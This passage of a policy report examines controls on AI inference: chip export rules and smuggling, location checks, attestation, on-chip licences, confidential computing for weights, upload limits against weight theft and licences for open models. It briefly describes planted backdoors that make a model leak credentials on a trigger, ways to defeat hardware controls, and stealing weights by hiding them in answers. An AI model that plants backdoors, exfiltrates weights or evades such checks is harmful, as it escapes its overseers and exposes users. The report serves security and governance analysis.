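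China's government held back many more, because it wants companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong have as much memory bandwidth as about 70 of the large data centres in the earlier hardware table. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping this generation to China. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

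The November rule on remote access also required exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. According to National Law Review, US-headquartered companies are exempt if they report their shipments every month.

Congress may soon pass three more laws. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. The January version, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), would have required a licence for chips above one performance threshold, banned those above a higher one, and let Congress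 stop individual licences. Eastland says the ban in the revised bill would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips.

### Have export controls limited inference in China?

Moonshot launched its K3 model on 17 July 2026. Two days later it said it was short of computing power and stopped taking new consumer subscriptions, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It published the model's weights on 27 July, so anyone with enough hardware could then run K3 themselves. The shortage limited how many people Moonshot could serve but did not stop the model from spreading.

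It is less clear how much the export controls contributed to the shortage. K3 is unusually large, and demand probably jumped when it launched. Companies that were free to buy any chip also had trouble finding capacity in 2026. But Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* names Nvidia's GB300 as the kind of chip K3 needs, and a Chinese company can't legally import it. The small host Umans AI could test K3 on a server with eight B300s, which are very similar to the GB300. Moonshot would have had to rent such a server abroad or use older or domestic chips.

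There is no good public figure for China's total inference capacity, but there are figures for some of its sources. US prosecutors allege that one scheme sent about $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025 and used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). At H100 server prices, that would be about 13,000 to 20,000 chips. A US senator's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of over $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines.

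Renting abroad is probably a larger source. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was already one of the largest customers of several US cloud companies, and that Chinese companies were using much of the roughly three gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in Malaysia. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year, about five or six times a year of its licensed sales to China at the autumn rate. Nvidia expects to sell the chips to other customers.

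Some of the hardware that Chinese companies rent may also end up in China. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In April, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of power capacity, enough to run roughly 38,000 accelerators, not counting cooling. The US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November.

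Supporters of tighter controls argue that Chinese developers still depend on American chips, so each chip they can't get reduces what they can offer. The chairman of the House committee on China used this argument to support the Chip Security Act. Belfield, one of the experts whose work is reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers smuggling relatively small and Chinese self-sufficiency years or decades away.

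Critics answer that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms have worked harder on their own accelerators since the 2022 bans, and that many now regard Huawei's as good enough for commercial use, though slower than Nvidia's. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones make evasion easy.

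The H200 decision partly tested the second view. If access to American chips slowed the switch to domestic ones, Chinese companies should have bought the American chips in large numbers, but their government kept most of them out. Relaxing the controls in 2026 therefore did little to slow the switch, although earlier bans may have helped persuade the Chinese government that it needed domestic chips.

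Controls on memory and chipmaking tools may now matter more for inference than controls on finished accelerators. K3 can already run on another vendor's GPUs, and 吕 reports that the model designed a small inference chip by itself in 48 hours. That chip has 0.277 MB of memory, so it would take more than five million of them to hold K3's weights. Chinese companies can design accelerators, but they also need to make fast memory in large quantities. The Match Act is partly aimed at this. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that supporters say the bill could stop the memory maker CXMT, among others, from getting advanced tools.

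### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would let someone check on a chip or disable it after it is sold. In April 2026, Ansari rated their readiness on the same four-point scale used in the later taxonomy of inference controls.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it would show about inference |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Software version in the near term; tamper-resistant version needs research | Only where the chip is |
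| Attestation | Commercial version in the near term; version that resists states needs research | Which software is running, if the report covers it |
| Usage reporting | Cloud records available now; tamper-resistant meters in chips need research | How hard the chip is working, and on what mix of tasks |
| Licences that can stop a chip | Needs research | Nothing on its own |

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

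1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server times the reply and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.
4. Other servers repeat the check, which narrows down where the chip can be.

Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a signal takes about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be on Hainan. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

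The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on a different machine in a permitted country. It also can't show who is using the chip, because someone in Shanghai can send prompts to a server in Malaysia that passes every check.

Nvidia already offers something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence software sends chip data to a service that Nvidia runs, and Tom's Hardware says Nvidia developed a way to estimate location from network delays. In early November Nvidia reportedly began requiring the software from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want official partner status. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested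 and possibly infeasible.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in one quarter, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. At the prices of complete racks, that would buy 1.5 to 2.6 million chips, so the software covers the equivalent of about 4 to 6 percent of one quarter's sales. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has announced no penalties for companies that don't comply. A smuggler can leave the software off, which would look suspicious only if someone kept a list of all the chips that should report.

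The Chip Security Act could create such a duty. The version that Eastland describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The choice matters because a company might satisfy an inventory requirement with records and occasional counts, which replica servers could defeat. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that the version a House committee passed in March also required chip makers to report credible signs of diversion.

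### Attestation and usage reporting

Attestation starts in the factory, where the maker puts a secret key into the chip. At startup, the chip accepts only firmware (its built-in software) signed by the maker. It then signs a report of what it has loaded, which an outside party can check using the maker's public records. Fleet Intelligence can perform attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

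This confirms that the chip is genuine, but doesn't show which model it runs. The report would also have to include the runtime and a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. A regulator could then confirm that a machine was running an approved model. But if the hash was unfamiliar, the regulator couldn't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one adjusted for customer service.

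Large models are harder to attest. Ansari found in April that the protected mode on Nvidia's GPUs did not yet support work spread across several GPUs, which would exclude K3. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's similar technology, for example by measuring the side effects of a computation or disturbing the processor's voltage. Attestation works best when the owner wants to prove something, such as when a developer releases the key to encrypted weights only to approved machines.

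Usage reporting can come from software on the server or from a meter inside the chip. Fleet Intelligence uses software. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the software records how busy each chip is, how much memory bandwidth it uses and how well its links to other chips perform. Converge Digest adds that the software collects power and temperature data.

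An observer can learn more about inference from these figures than from a cloud company's power readings. One person using K3 on eight GB300s takes up about 24 percent of their memory bandwidth and at most 0.3 percent of their arithmetic capacity. Hardly any training job would produce that combination. A busy service that runs decode on separate machines would also show heavy memory use on those machines. But the figures don't show what the prompts contain, and an owner with full control of the server can change its software or disconnect it from the network.

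A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool. One design Ansari describes spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, using less than 1 percent of its area. Another routes all the chip's traffic through a separate processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt counters the H100 already has for debugging, though owners could probably tamper with them.

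Most of these meters would count arithmetic operations, which again suits training better than inference. One H100 at full speed can perform all the operations needed to generate the output of the ten-million-token attack with K3 in 35 minutes, so a limit low enough to stop the attack would make the chip useless for ordinary work. A meter that also counted bytes read from memory would measure inference better, but it still couldn't distinguish harmful from ordinary use.

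### Licences that can stop a chip

With a licence built into the hardware, a chip works only as long as an outside authority keeps approving it:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that contains this number and a fixed amount of use.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds the permitted use to its allowance. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice.
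4. Each computation reduces the allowance, and when it runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

The authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence if the chip is found in the wrong country. This would give a chip maker some of the power that a cloud company has over rented machines, but nobody sells chips with such licences for this purpose. Nvidia says its GPUs have no remote off-switch.

In one proposal, an expired licence reduces the chip to 1 percent of its computing performance. If that slowed only arithmetic, it would barely affect private use of a large model, because generating an answer for one person using K3 on eight GB300s takes less than 1 percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity. A 100,000-token prompt would take at least four minutes to process instead of a few seconds, but the answer would then appear at normal speed. An effective design would have to restrict memory bandwidth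 too.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides likely attackers into companies, well-funded non-state groups and states. Companies would mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded group might disturb a chip's voltage while the chip checks a licence, and a state laboratory could cut into the chip and rewire it. Ansari argues that these physical attacks wouldn't scale to thousands of chips, so a licence could still be useful if tampering left evidence for inspectors.

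That is more reassuring for training than for inference. Training a frontier model requires unlocking tens of thousands of chips, while running K3 requires only eight B300s. Inspectors would also have to find those eight before any evidence of tampering could help.

Restricting the links between chips has a similar problem. One proposal would limit data transfer to less than 1 GB a second outside an approved group of chips. This would obstruct training, although Ansari warns that newer training methods need much less communication. A model that fits inside one group would run normally. Even if an operator split a 70-billion-parameter model between two groups, only about 16 kilobytes would pass between them for each new token, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at 1 GB a second.

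Many governments would probably object to letting another country switch off their computers. Some designs require several governments to agree before a chip stops, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Time is another difficulty. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that meters in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started in December 2026, the meters would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By the earlier forecast, a model with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability would be able to run on a gaming graphics card by June 2028 at the latest.

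### The hardware outside these controls

A gaming card can run a 30-billion-parameter model, and export rules already stop Nvidia from selling its most powerful cards in China. C4ADS found the chip used in the RTX 4090 gaming card in smuggled shipments. Outside the countries under US controls, anyone can buy such a card without saying what it is for. Yet when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the AI Overwatch Act, he said that Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked if the issue were only video games.

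Nvidia's revenue is a starting point for estimating how much capacity a rule limited to data-centre chips would cover. Data-centre products brought in 93 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That figure overstates their share of capacity, because gaming cards have more memory bandwidth for their price and Nvidia's revenue leaves out ordinary computers.

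The estimate below converts revenue into memory and bandwidth using rack prices of $3 million to $5 million. It treats all of Nvidia's other revenue as RTX 5090 sales, at prices from $1,999 (the launch price) to $8,500. It assumes companies sell about 60 million PCs a quarter, each with 16 GB of memory and 100 GB/s of bandwidth.

| New hardware in one quarter | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
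| Nvidia data-centre products | 430–720 million GB | 12–21 million TB/s |
| Nvidia's other products | 30–130 million GB | 2–7 million TB/s |
| Ordinary PCs | 960 million GB | 6 million TB/s |
| **Share in data-centre products** | **28–42%** | **48–73%** |

The estimate leaves out accelerators from other makers, which would raise the data-centre share, and Macs and phones, which would lower it. Other programs also use much of a PC's memory. Still, a rule limited to data-centre chips would probably miss between a quarter and a half of new inference capacity measured by bandwidth, and more than half measured by memory.

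How much of the missed capacity is usable depends on the model. Almost none of it could serve K3 to thousands of people, because a PC can't hold the model and serves only one user at a time, so the rule would cover nearly all the capacity that could run a large service. But almost any of those 60 million PCs could run an 8-billion-parameter model privately for one person.

Built-in controls would also miss chips already sold, since nobody can add a tamper-resistant meter to a finished chip. These chips' share of data-centre capacity shrinks quickly while sales grow. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, and at that pace one year's sales roughly equal those of all earlier years combined. A built-in control could therefore cover about half of the capacity within a year of appearing in every new chip. But the older chips would keep working, and a few of them are enough for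 a single attack. Software checks and legal duties can cover some of these older chips sooner. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper chips that customers already own, and the November rule also covers existing data centres abroad.

Extending built-in controls to gaming cards and PCs would close more of the gap, but location checks would tell a company or government where people live, and licences would let it switch off their computers. Ansari cites a study by Puri which found that lowering computing limits enough to block attacks with small models would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses. Even then, the controls would apply only to new machines, so the people most determined to avoid them could keep their old ones.

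## Placing controls on weights and software

A developer that keeps its weights unpublished can control which machines run them, even machines it doesn't own, by encrypting the files and releasing the key only to machines that pass a check. Someone who steals the encrypted files can't run the model, however much hardware they have. Published weights can't be protected this way, so the remaining controls are mostly licence terms and software settings, which a determined user can ignore.

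### Releasing the key only to approved machines

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how a developer can put a closed model on a server without letting the server's owner read it. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a self-contained software computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. The process has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, prepares the virtual machine's software, and writes a policy that lists the hardware and software it accepts.
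2. The server's owner downloads the files and starts the virtual machine.
3. The processor and the GPUs produce signed attestation reports.
4. A key-release service compares the reports with the policy. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the virtual machine.
5. The runtime decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and begins answering requests.

Prompts, answers and the KV cache also stay in the protected area. The customer can check the same reports before sending any text. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that private use of a closed model requires both the model owner and the customer to make this check.

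The policy can restrict how customers use a model as well as protect it from theft. A developer could approve only a runtime that includes the developer's content filter. It could also stop releasing keys to a customer who breaks the contract, which is the closest it can come to switching off a model on another company's server. A copy that is already running would keep working until its next restart, unless its software has to renew the key regularly.

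Nvidia's protected mode was once limited to one GPU but can now cover several GPUs within a single server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across eight B200s and also encrypted the links between the chips.

### Whom the arrangement depends on

Encryption removes the need to trust the server's owner with the weights, but the developer and the customer still depend on several other parties:

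| Party | What it could still do |
|---|---|
| Server's owner | Switch the machine off or block its network connection |
| Key-release service | Give the key to a machine that the developer didn't approve |
| Developer | Supply software that secretly records the customer's prompts |
| Chip maker | Lose control of the signing keys, so that others can forge reports |

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design also doesn't protect against flaws in the runtime, physical attacks, or side channels (clues such as timing that reveal what a chip is doing). The lack of physical protection matters most when the server is in the customer's building, because the customer can open the server and work on it for months.

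Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) discusses the security that the most dangerous models would need, citing a report by RAND, a US research organisation, that defines five levels of security for weights. For the top two levels, which should withstand leading state hackers, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attack. The code that handles the weights should also be fixed in advance, audited and signed. Nvidia's documented design doesn't meet the physical condition on its own, so a developer would have to add guards, locks or sealed cases.

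### How much speed it costs

Measured slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third:

| Chips | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One H100 | 4–8% in one study, 15–17% in another |
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% |
| One B200, standard software | 35–39% |

The lower H100 figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference*, by Chrapek and Copik (2025). The higher ones come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Mozilla's advertising subsidiary Anonym. The second paper reports speed drops of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models, but these are percentages of the slower speed. As percentages of the normal speed, the drops are 15.0 and 17.5 percent. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token.

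Most of the slowdown on B200s comes from communication, since the chips' arithmetic is hardly affected. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In Asad and Grunseid's test, producing one token for each of eight users took about 181 of these instructions. Sending them one at a time took 6.4 milliseconds with protection on and 2.6 with it off. When the software recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a single instruction, the times were 2.59 and 2.50 milliseconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar bottleneck on the H200, and the slowdown shrank as inputs and batches grew. A busy service therefore slows down less than a model run by one person for their own use.

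The B200 figures call for some caution because both researchers work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests it sells this technology. But even their results show that careless configuration is expensive. On a server with eight B300s at $62,496 a month, the extra capacity needed to make up for a 3 percent loss costs about $1,900 a month, compared with about $34,000 for a 35 percent loss.

These tests did not include a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs more than eight B200s. Running a protected model across several servers is harder, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure it.

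### Which companies say they use it

Google's Gemini is the clearest case of a closed model running on other people's machines. In April 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install in their own data centres. The preview uses confidential computing on Blackwell chips. NVIDIA emphasised that customers' prompts stay private. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that the setup protects the model's owner against unauthorised access and tampering.

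Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is meant to keep prompts and answers unreadable to everyone who runs it, including Cohere. This means Cohere can't monitor conversations for misuse as an ordinary host can. A misuse filter would have to run inside the protected area.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's design as research into protecting its weights and its users' data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines with some form of confidential computing. Companies have so far advertised confidential computing mostly as a way to keep customers' data private, so public claims show little about how many closed models depend on it to protect their weights.

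### Models on phones and laptops

Phones and laptops offer much weaker protection. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that confidential virtual machines are a feature of modern server processors. Phones often have a smaller protected area, such as Arm's TrustZone. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, notes that early versions of such technology had little memory and needed specially written software. Limited memory is a problem because a model with 3 billion parameters takes 1.5 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

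An app maker can still encrypt the model file and have the app fetch a key after checking that nobody has modified the phone's operating system. This should hardly slow the model down, since the phone decrypts the file only when loading it. But the weights then sit in ordinary memory, where someone with full control of the phone can copy them. A developer that ships a model to millions of phones should assume that somebody will eventually extract it.

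### Why a large file is harder to steal

An intruder who gets past the encryption still has to send the weights out of the building, and the time this takes depends on their size:

> time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

The table compares K3's 2.8 trillion parameters with a 30-billion-parameter model, both at 4 bits:

| Outgoing rate | 1.4 TB | 15 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 130 days | 33 hours |
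| 10 megabits a second | 13 days | 3.3 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 31 hours | 20 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 19 minutes | 12 seconds |

A limit on outgoing traffic can give a security team days to notice the theft of a large model, but not of a small one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which announced a stricter set of safeguards, says the company has preliminary limits of this kind that rely on the size of the weights. It doesn't give a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Two people also have to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic designed these measures to stop attackers other than states.

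The limit can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, uses a rough estimate that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day, about the size of a frontier model. An attacker who took over all of that traffic could steal the weights in a day. But as a reader of the post pointed out, every customer's request would fail during those 24 hours, and somebody would notice.

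The attacker's speed depends on how many servers they control. A busy K3 server sends out about 84 kilobytes of text a second. If each server is limited to that rate, stealing the 1.4 TB of weights through one server takes 193 days. An attacker who controls a thousand servers needs 4.6 hours if they replace every answer with pieces of the weights, or 19 days if they use only 1 percent of the traffic to avoid attention. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* also argues that an attacker needs a large share of the traffic. It predicts that a top model's total lifetime output will be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights.

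Rinberg and colleagues suggest compressing the text before it leaves, which lets the developer lower the limit without turning customers away. If compression made the text ten times smaller, the developer could lower the limit tenfold, and every theft above would take ten times as long. But the attacker can compress the weights. A K3-sized model takes 594 GB in Unsloth's "1-bit" version, which would cut the time by more than half but leave the thief with a worse model.

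Such limits have to apply everywhere the weights are. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Claude's weights are in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which gives an attacker more places to try. These limits also protect only the weights. RAND points out that the ideas behind a model can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, although a thief with only the ideas would still have to train the model.

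### Checking which model produced an answer

A customer who pays for one model can't easily tell whether the host is running a cheaper one, such as a heavily compressed version. A regulator that has approved a particular model has the same problem. Ansari lists lying about which model is running as one way a host could defeat controls.

A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. According to MIRI, the method slows inference by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold slowdown would reduce K3 on eight GB300s from 111 tokens a second to one token every nine seconds.

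Rerunning some of the work is more practical. A device on the network cable records a server's inputs and outputs, and a second group of machines repeats part of the computation to check that the results match. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes of the recording device. Checking an answer takes less time than generating it because the checker can process the full text at once, like a prompt.

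A checker can repeat a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. If it samples 1 percent and the host uses the wrong model every time, the host has a 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, chance of escaping detection over 500 answers. If the host cheats on only one answer in a hundred, the checker would need records of about 30,000 answers, at the same sampling rate, for a 95 percent chance of catching it.

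These calculations assume that the checker can always recognise a wrong answer. But two kinds of chip may round numbers differently, so an honest host's results won't always match the checker's exactly. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest host could use that tolerance to hide mild quantization. The checker also needs the weights, which the developer of a closed model may not want to hand over. One option is to run the check in a confidential virtual machine. Another is to rely on attestation alone, which takes much less computing but depends on the chip maker's keys.

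Rerunning would also make it harder to steal weights by hiding them in answers, since the altered answers wouldn't match those from the rerun. But it can't detect the use of a copy that somebody has already taken elsewhere.

### Licences for published weights

Once a developer publishes weights unencrypted, it can no longer control access by withholding a key, but it can still set legal conditions. K3's weights came with the Kimi K3 License, which 吕 describes as a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. Willison notes that Moonshot itself no longer calls it a modified MIT licence, and that its terms go further than those of the earlier model K2, which only required large products to display the model's name.

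The licence published by Moonshot AI lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the model free of charge, with these main conditions:

- **Large hosts.** A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.
- **Large products.** A commercial product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
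- **Exemptions.** Neither condition applies to a company's internal use, or to anyone who gets K3 through Moonshot or a certified partner.

The hosting condition covers services where customers control what goes into the model. It leaves out finished products that use K3 only within particular features, and services that merely pass requests to another host.

The $20 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, one B300 server running at the best published throughput would bring in about $9.9 million a year, so even a company that only hosts K3 would need an agreement once it had three busy servers.

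These terms affect the companies that serve most K3 users, and Moonshot's contracts with them could include safety conditions. Databricks, a data and AI company that offers Kimi models, already passes some conditions on to its customers, such as a ban on using the models to build competing ones. But the public licence has no safety conditions beyond a requirement to obey the law. An attacker who rents a server for private use doesn't need an agreement with Moonshot, and would be unlikely to ask for one even if it were required.

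Other developers set stricter terms. According to BestHub, a site for programmers, MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model. A developer has to find a violation and sue to enforce such terms, so the terms work best against companies with a public product and money to lose.

### Signatures and tampered models

A developer can sign its weights so that users can detect changes. The developer calculates a hash of the files and signs the hash with a private key. A user calculates the hash of the downloaded copy and checks it against the signature with the developer's public key.

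Checking a model's hash protects users from tampered copies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the altered model ran in a programming tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's login credentials. In another experiment, researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a change, but a hash check would reveal it.

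A valid signature shows only that the file is what the developer published. The developer could have included a backdoor, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. Signing also doesn't restrict who runs the model. Someone who wants a version modified to remove refusals will ignore the missing signature.

### Repositories and runtimes

A repository, a site that distributes models, can scan uploads, require users to accept terms, and delete a model. Deletion stops new downloads from that site, but K3's licence allows anyone who has the files to publish them elsewhere. Researchers at the security company F5 warn that a repository's scan doesn't guarantee that a file is safe. Many model files use Pickle, a format that can run hidden programs when someone opens the file.

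Newer formats such as Safetensors, which K3 uses, store only numbers, but the files distributed with the weights can still contain programs. For one common library, the instructions on K3's Hugging Face page turn on a setting that lets code from the repository run on the user's computer. A careful company would read that code first or use a runtime with built-in support for K3.

A runtime could refuse to load unsigned weights, check prompts against a filter, or keep a log. Its default settings affect the many people who never change them. But anyone can edit an open-source runtime such as vLLM or SGLang to remove these controls, then share the altered version. Even if every major project adopted the same control, users could keep running an older copy without it.

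Users can't easily alter the chip maker's signed firmware, but it isn't a good place for a filter because the instructions the chip receives at that level are to multiply tables of numbers. These look much the same whether a model is explaining a recipe or planning an attack.

### What organisations have to supply themselves

A company that switches from a hosted model to open weights takes over work that the provider used to do. In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on this. Help Net Security reports that the guidance divides the risks into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

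The guidance recommends checking where a model came from before testing how it behaves. If the files are unsigned, the company should record their integrity as an open risk. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance, so a company that compresses K3 to fit its servers shouldn't assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

Once the model is in use, the company needs its own input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. It should also watch for changes to the repository, new variants of the model, newly reported flaws and new kinds of misuse. The guidance emphasizes these outer layers because a company can update a filter quickly but may have to wait much longer for retrained weights.

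Both companies profit from wider use of open models, but their advice fits the evidence on tampering. They acknowledge that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. However, the advice is voluntary and useful mainly to organisations that want to run a model safely.

### US export controls on closed models

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control weights directly. Its AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of certain closed models, but not published weights. It would also have set new limits on chip exports, which varied by destination country.

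The controls never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) explains that the bureau published three guidance documents the same day, covering Chinese chips, diversion through third countries, and the consequences of helping to train or run Chinese models. The guidance was not a regulation, but the law firm warned that it could lead to licence requirements for some AI-related deals.

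On 12 June 2026 the government returned to controlling particular models when it placed an export control on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026), the order followed a report of a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN learned that the report came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

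The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models four days later. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

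The 2025 rule concerned sending weights abroad, while the 2026 order stopped people from using hosted models whose weights stayed in place. The order worked quickly because one company controlled all access to the models. A similar order could stop American companies from hosting K3, but it couldn't disable copies that people in other countries have already downloaded.
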